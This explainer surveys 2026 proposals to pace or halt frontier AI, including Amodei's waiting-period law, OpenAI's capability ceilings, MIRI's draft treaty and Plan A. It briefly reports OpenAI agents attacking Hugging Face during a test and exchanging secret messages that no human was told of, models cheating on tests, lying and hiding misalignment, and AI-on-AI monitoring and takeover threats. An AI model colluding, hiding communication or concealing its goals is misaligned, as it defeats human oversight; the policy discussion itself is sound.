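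Amodei argues that both sides could accept the speed limit without losing much. According to ABC News, he said that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" means giving up "relatively little strategic advantage" and might make AI much safer. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties limited the destruction a war could cause but left each country with its deterrent.

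The comparison with the missile treaties works if both countries slow down in proportion. The leader then keeps its advantage in capability, and the follower needs longer to close the gap. That appeals to the United States but gives China a reason to ask for something in return. The treaties also limited two arsenals of similar size, whereas by Amodei's account one side is now ahead in AI.

### A law for frontier companies

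Amodei's essay of 30 November was mostly about step two. He outlined five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first principle is risk assessment. Anthropic has long supported assessments for models that companies sell. Amodei would now require an assessment of alignment, monitoring and security each time a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally. A model used only inside a company may still misbehave or be stolen. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

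Under the second principle, government agencies or government-licensed organisations would subject frontier models to "rigorous, mandatory testing" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The tests would cover biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The government could block the release, internal use or training of any model that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

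The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so that a company could no longer decide for itself whether to let them in.

The fourth principle, the speed limit, is the 60 to 90 day waiting period. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. As Gould and Bostock quote him, the wait would act as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", much as control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb some of the neutrons to keep the chain reaction steady.

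The proposal's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater". A company could improve its model in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to trigger the wait. When Lifland and his colleagues modelled the proposal, they assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, which they considered generous. Even so, they expect the proposed wait to delay the most advanced AI by months, as do Gould and Bostock, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

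In the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, having proposed both methods in September. Thresholds give companies a reason to work on safety, because those with better evidence of safety get through sooner, whereas a cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally.

That is a real advantage, provided that someone can tell whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause in February, partly because its thresholds had proved blurry. Another reason was that rivals would not stop too. A law covering every frontier company in the country would largely remove that second problem, but a government agency would still have to judge unclear evidence. The agency could at least require development to wait for slow laboratory trials to finish. Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the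 computing power that companies use for AI research, partly because of problems like these.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. A government agency could prevent a company from training a frontier model if the agency judged the model too capable for its safeguards. This goes well beyond the July statement, which asked the US government only to support the development of tools.

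Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than federal law in most areas. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is otherwise quite critical of the essay, strongly agrees with him about states and liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that liability is vital but gives companies too weak an incentive to be enough on its own.

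Nearly all of this is domestic law. Amodei intends the principles for other countries too, but Lifland noticed that Amodei said little about international coordination in November and seemed to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. If so, that is a marked change of emphasis from the July statement, whose signatories specifically asked for an international effort.

### What rival leaders endorsed

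Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded on the day Amodei's September essay appeared. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right", then reminded readers of his own earlier warnings and said that human-level AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Altman called embedded evaluators, who would check on AI companies, a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. He also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it worked on safety. Gibson reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. He had therefore accepted the goal of pacing, but left open how much OpenAI would slow down and what rule would hold it to that.

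In his post, Musk did not commit xAI to evaluators, a waiting period or any other limit, and "Dario is right" could mean that he agreed about the danger, the remedy or both.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also agreed within hours, according to an earlier post by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, had already named Hassabis in her comment as one of several prominent leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down. But his agreement that the industry should pace itself does not settle whether Google would accept a checkpoint or keep its newest model out of its own research.

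OpenAI gave a fuller answer in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued that AI should increase people's power over their own lives and leave them in control of the future. They saw this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They wanted to keep competition, which they credited with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

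*People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. The first was that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second was that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Amodei proposed a very similar checkpoint on the same day.

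Amodei's speed limit would only delay AI from reaching a given level of capability, while a limit relative to people is a ceiling that AI stays below until somebody raises it. The ceiling is stricter in principle, but OpenAI's is supposed to move, so its effect depends heavily on who moves it. Downes, who writes about technology and education, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

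A ceiling also needs a measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, and Amodei credited the company for it. In its usual sense, perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If OpenAI means perplexity in this sense, the measure could miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a model could become considerably more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

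The two companies differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants legislation and an agency that can stop a training run. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on the limits. Parekh found no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement in their essay. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop voluntarily. It disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. But without an enforcer, limits would bind only the companies that accepted them, and only for as long as they chose, as with the pledges that 16 companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

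## The case for stopping or delaying for years

Some critics think Amodei's speed limit would be far too weak even if every company obeyed it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race towards superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, and argued that the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he decided that 85 km/h was a fairer comparison.

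He backed this up with a quick sum. Suppose Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it reaches one that it can no longer stop. A 14-day wait after each gives the world an extra 84 days. Even that assumes that research stands still during each wait, and Häggström suspects that six generations may be far too many. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would give 12 to 18 months. (Research would not stand still, which is why Gould and Bostock put the delay from a 60-day wait at only 126 days.)

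Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that. Under the more detailed plans, governments would make everyone stop.

### The argument for a halt

People who want a halt reason roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and developers are not on course to find out before they build one.
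2. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone or take control permanently, so nobody would get a second try.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce an AI that dangerous.
4. Developers everywhere must therefore stop making AI more capable well before that point, and start again only when they know how to do it safely.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defend this argument and turn it into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. As evidence that alignment is unsolved, they mostly point to developers' continuing failures at easier problems. Users can trick leading models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and models cheat on tests and lie to users despite efforts to stop them.

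Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gave another reason for pessimism in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face attack because investigators discovered it. A more capable model might realise that it was misaligned and hide this until hiding no longer mattered, so developers could not rely on finding and fixing each fault. He also expects that companies will have to stop and redo some of their work several times on the way to superintelligence, which would take far more than a few months.

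Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

The main reason to prefer a halt to Amodei's checkpoints is uncertainty about where the danger begins. A checkpoint works only if evaluators recognise a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They would therefore limit computing power to well below the level at which they expect danger.

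Opponents reject different parts of this reasoning. Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but thinks developers can learn to align AI as they go, given an extra year or two. Kokotajlo agrees that alignment is unsolved and that failure could be final, but he thinks companies could safely go somewhat further before stopping, because people could still contain AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, deny that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor.

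The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers would study existing models, which are much more informative than those of 2023. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, and nobody could experiment on those systems during a halt.

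### A draft treaty for a halt

Countries that joined MIRI's draft agreement would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the practical limits apply to training and depend on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses.

| Training run | Rule |
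|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run beforehand, use only approved techniques and need written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with similar exemptions |

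The training cap in MIRI's draft treaty would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The cap is the same as the one Miotti proposed in 2023, but unlike his treaty, MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the cap. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could recall those models. The draft's limit on further training would at least prevent large changes to them.

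The draft also controls chips to make secret training impractical. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a facility that the government had declared and inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A person with 16 undeclared chips could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would take a long time.

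Countries would have 120 days to find and declare the larger clusters. Companies could still own their big data centres and leave them where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, approve training techniques and decide which research to restrict. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

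A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's approval. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Each country would also run its own checks, drawing on its intelligence services, so a veto would not leave the other country without any information.

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build superintelligence would have a strong incentive to ignore that condition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

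If someone broke the rules, members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could also use these measures against countries that never joined. The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States are the best placed to cheat, and a threat to bomb a data centre in either country would be less credible and far more dangerous to act on.

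The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. They don't set exact conditions for lifting it, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of success over several years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project that the whole world could monitor.

Scher and colleagues list considerable drawbacks to the agreement, which would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Inspectors might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues still consider the agreement less of a threat to freedom than the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They concede that governments do not yet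 have the political will to sign. They believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it at once, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They hoped to halt AI development before that changed, since inspectors would otherwise also have to check what running models were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI now use finished models for much of their research. The group's July 2026 abstract, published in conference proceedings, still proposes limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research. A treaty drafted now would probably also need detailed rules on how companies may use the models they already have.

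### Banning research

Compute multipliers, which reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, would soon undermine a cap on training. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress.

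The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. The technical body would class each kind of restricted research as "controlled", meaning governments would monitor it, or "banned", meaning nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

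Under these rules, a team training a small model to find tumours in scans could continue, but a student who discovered how to halve the cost of training a general language model probably could not publish the method. The draft provides for secure channels to report and contain accidental discoveries of this kind.

It is harder to decide whether a halt should cover alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, helps models do what people want and has also made them much more useful. An official considering a similar technique during a halt would have to guess which effect mattered more. If officials were cautious, the halt could slow the alignment research it is supposed to make time for.

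Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research ban partly because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials could interview researchers and track where they work. But according to the draft, a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it would be hard to verify.

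Governments have restricted research before. Under a US law of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even when private researchers produce it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested it. Nuclear weapons research began largely inside governments, whereas tens of thousands of people in companies and universities already know how to build AI. Cryptography may be a closer comparison because, like AI research, it had many civilian uses. US export rules held back its private development until the government relaxed them in 1996.

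Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a reader argued for penalties on researchers who shared advances. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably damage public understanding of AI risks and of companies' evidence for safety. He was open to a stricter plan if it had enough political support and someone could reduce those harms.

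### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a scenario released in July 2026 that sets out what Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think governments should do. It recommends a deal to delay superintelligence, which in the scenario would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040. The group would also require companies to publish their research. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a prediction, and ended with either human extinction or a few people holding power irreversibly.

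In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains its stages. In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it shares some of the same fears and, since it is losing the race, would welcome an enforced tie. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, locate about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit.

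From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, if people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over things such as nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders continue to make everyday policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after this handover. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

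The United States and China would have to agree first, followed eventually by every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify what those companies were doing. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate itself first and then invite China to do the same. He believes Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, democracies acting alone could gain more time than the six to twelve months implied by their lead.

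Plan A's alignment work would begin with AIs that nobody fully trusts. Companies would keep them in secure data centres with connections too slow to copy out their weights in a reasonable time. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report suspicious behaviour to people. Researchers would try to make the AIs reliable enough to do honest alignment research, and then give them much more of it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

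MIRI's researchers would have developers stop before building such AIs. They think that early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They also doubt that people could be confident of controlling either kind. Anthropic's April experiment, in which agents outperformed two researchers on an alignment problem, is somewhat encouraging for Kokotajlo, but it provides little evidence about whether AIs could do most alignment research without people to set and score the problems.

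Life would still change very quickly during the delay. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a payment to every citizen replaces wages.

Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness as a way to learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them. But publication would also help slower developers, and possibly secret projects, catch up. Plan A's designers want companies and countries to catch up because they fear a monopoly on powerful AI. They rely on chip controls to keep secret projects small. They would also try to slow the discovery of better algorithms,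 though without the penalties MIRI proposes for publishing them.

The designers aim for 2040 partly for political reasons. Arms agreements often collapse. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also become dangerous after more than a decade, and better chips and algorithms would make training harder to monitor. MIRI's open-ended halt faces the same problems, although its research ban is meant to address the last one.

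If Plan A collapsed, countries would have perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it, and could race faster than before. The plan therefore calls for destroying, in that case, the data centres built since the deal. That would return everyone roughly to where they started, but each country would have to let its most valuable equipment be destroyed just as trust broke down.

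Plan A's designers put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He thinks the alternatives are worse, but he is less sure about a full shutdown, which the scenario includes as an option called Plan S. In the discussion under the announcement, he wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

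### A pause and a ban in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to start with American law. In September, in *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) pointed to messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another during the Hugging Face attack, including "We should obey collective." He wrote that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that none had told a human.

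Later that month, Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If regulators wrote the rules quickly, the pause could be short, even with alignment still unsolved. The ban is stricter than MIRI's draft, which would eventually let the world build superintelligence if it could do so safely.

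Sanders later told the Senate that critics might call him an alarmist but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But his bill could not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### The reply from supporters of pacing

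Amodei replies that a halt is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. If only democracies stopped, China could overtake them. But MIRI's draft would bind China from the first day, so China would not get ahead if it joined and kept its word. The draft would also allow members to act against countries that stayed out. Amodei's objection is strongest if China refuses to join, or joins and cheats.

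He also thinks people would die because a halt would delay cures. Kokotajlo argues that today's AI, with no further improvement, would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. That is a reasonable answer to fears of economic stagnation, but it does not address the harm to patients whose diseases only a more capable AI could cure.

Amodei's speed limit would also need China's cooperation if it were to last much longer than the American lead, and it might be harder to check than a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can tell whether someone is training a new model much more easily than they can tell what an existing one is doing. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs would look for training, but to enforce a waiting period they would have to establish that a finished model, which the company might already be running for safety tests or customers,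 was not also helping to design its successor.

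## The case against slowing down

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt both want governments to help slow AI development, though they disagree about how much time the world needs. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, opposes any slowdown. Six days after Amodei's September essay, he called on the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, doesn't mind if companies slow down, but he opposes most of what they want from the government to do so.

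### The American lead

In September, Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and dismissed the fears in front of the audience. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he compared data centres to oil as a source of wealth for the next 20 to 25 years. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

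Someone can share Trump's worry about China without thinking AI is safe. A law would bind American companies, while Chinese restraint would depend on promises the United States might be unable to check. The American lead is short, so even a modest slowdown could use it up. Whichever country is ahead when AI transforms warfare and industry may stay ahead permanently.

That is a serious objection to a law that slows only American companies, which is most of what Amodei proposed in November. It is much weaker against an international limit, which could preserve the American lead. A lead is also worth having only if the winner can control what it builds. In Grace's game, racing is the best move regardless of what the rival does, but only if the chance of destroying everything is fairly low.

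In June, Trump's administration itself blocked an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, before letting companies and government agencies use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The decision concerned access rather than research, but it put safeguards ahead of speed.

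Huang unintentionally offers another reply. He told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that the United States should worry more about spreading AI through its industries than about the race to build the best model, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026). If adoption decides which country benefits, a few months' delay at the frontier would set the United States back fairly little, because American hospitals and factories can keep adopting existing models. Huang also wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, since an accident in either could hurt both.

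### Slowing down without the government

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September. He argued that their companies were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". But he told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had cited. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) describes his reply as a challenge to companies that did not need Washington's permission.

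The challenge is fair, because a company that believes its next model could be catastrophic can delay that model today. Anthropic partly took up this challenge on 30 November. Besides the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Eadicicco (2026) led with that pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more.

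Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also noted that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had delayed some of its own training in September, has also acknowledged that slowing down is a competitive disadvantage. So companies can slow down voluntarily, but their delays so far have lasted only weeks. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would also leave out Google, xAI and every Chinese developer.

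Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, and from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears. Product liability also normally applies to products that a company has put on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

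### Lives and growth lost to delay

The investor Marc Andreessen made the most uncompromising version of this objection in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people was "a form of murder". Amodei accepts much of the premise, since he also expects slower AI to delay cures. If he is right, a year's delay would mean that some people die who could have been saved, and supporters of delay need to explain what the year would achieve.

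About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would lose 20 million lives, and suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. On these rough assumptions, the delay saves more lives than it loses on average if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million ÷ 8 billion). Lowering the chance from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, four times as many as the delay would lose.

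The numbers are only illustrative, and changing them moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumptions about a one-year delay | Cut in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Costs 20 million lives; a catastrophe would kill everyone | 0.25 percentage points |
| Costs 60 million lives, as if AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Costs 20 million lives; a catastrophe would kill one person in ten | 2.5 points |
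| Holds up cures by only three months, costing 5 million lives | 0.06 points |
| Costs 2% of all later income; a catastrophe would end all income | 2 points |

The last row is about growth. If advanced AI adds two percentage points to annual growth, a year's delay leaves the world about 2% poorer in every later year. Someone who expects AI to add 30 points would need the delay to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 23 percentage points, a very large reduction. The required reduction is smaller if extra income matters less to people who are already rich. When the benefit is measured in lives saved, the required reduction is much smaller still if we count the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent.

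On the first row's figures, a person who puts the total risk at 0.1% should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe, while a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone dies should accept it if it removes one-fortieth of that risk. So people disagree mostly about how large the danger is and whether waiting reduces it at all. A delay that lets a less careful developer take the lead, or ends in a sudden jump in capability, could both lead to deaths and raise the risk.

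The proposals closest to becoming law would also delay progress by less than a year. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, which lowers the first bar to roughly 0.09 points. Amodei wrote in September, "Progress will still seem fast" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

A slowdown also has a more immediate economic cost. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5% of US output next year, so a decision that frightens investors could hurt the whole economy. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. The amount of investment at risk depends on the rule. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not.

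### Who would write the rules

Critics suspect the leading AI companies of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it and uses the rules against competitors. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts the All-In podcast with David Sacks, objects that rules written by incumbents would lock out rivals and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify.

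Sacks made a related accusation in July, during a dispute over whether to treat Chinese open-weight models as products of stolen intellectual property. That would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", he said, and he thought Anthropic simply didn't want the competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his examples, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which had both trained their own models on top of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. (Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman, signed the July statement, so a company can depend on open models and still have leaders who want tools for pacing.)

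Huang argues that companies need open models to keep control of their own data and know-how, and that openness lets the whole technical community test and strengthen models. He would regulate applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars, but not the underlying technology, according to 林 (2026), *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*.

Amodei's law should not affect most start-ups, which are nowhere near the frontier, but it would affect an open-weight developer that caught up. If a checkpoint requires a company to show that thieves cannot steal its model's weights, a company that intends to publish them can never pass. The rule would in effect ban open-weight models above that threshold, whether or not that was its purpose. Supporters of pacing can reply that safety may require a ban because nobody can recall a dangerous model after publication, but they should then defend the rule as a ban.

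The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that a pause does not look like regulatory capture. A captured regulator usually burdens newcomers while established companies carry on. A pause at the frontier would stop the leaders first, while those behind could keep catching up until they reached the limit. This seems right about capture, but it is a weaker answer to Sacks's charge of a "cartel". Cartel members profit by jointly restricting their own output, and leading companies that agreed to train fewer models could save billions on computing power while still selling their existing models.

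The companies' motives are hard to judge from share prices. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its November measures, according to Parekh, but they had dipped below their initial offering price the week before, and AI shares had fallen after the September essay. Investors may have liked the restraint or been relieved that it was so limited.

Opponents of a slowdown also have commercial interests. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, reports Huang's suggestion that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch, and points out that Huang's own company, Nvidia, supplies the chips. Nvidia has also bought the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Wallstreetcn.

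### Huang's doubts about the danger

Huang said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control, then called for full speed weeks later. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, compares his earlier statement with his later claim that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Huang also questioned Amodei in person at the White House about Amodei's warnings, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*.

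Huang explained his reasons most fully in the interview with Klein. He said the Hugging Face attack had revealed two engineering problems: OpenAI had not isolated its agents properly, and nobody had told them which ways of reaching their goal were off limits. He argued that companies should fix such problems before they sell anything. He dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction as unscientific, and recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists.

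Experts have made bad predictions about AI. But one forecast Huang calls wrong, that AI would soon write 90% of code, seems to have been merely early at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. A poor record is also a reason to distrust any confident estimate, high or low, including zero.

Huang describes recursive self-improvement as a collection of sensible methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on data that models generate. He says a company can use them internally and test the product before release. Testing at that point, like a release review, would leave the company free to use an untested model in its own research. Huang's answer to experiments that a laboratory cannot contain is harsher than Amodei's. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying "we have to shut the labs down".

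Huang also supports outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable, and he expects that balance to flip. With a fixed budget, a laboratory that went from 80% to 20% would cut its capabilities work by three quarters, which might slow progress more than Amodei's waiting period would. Huang sees no need for an agreement because he rejects the idea that anyone is forcing the laboratories to rush. Klein doubted that the laboratories could police themselves.

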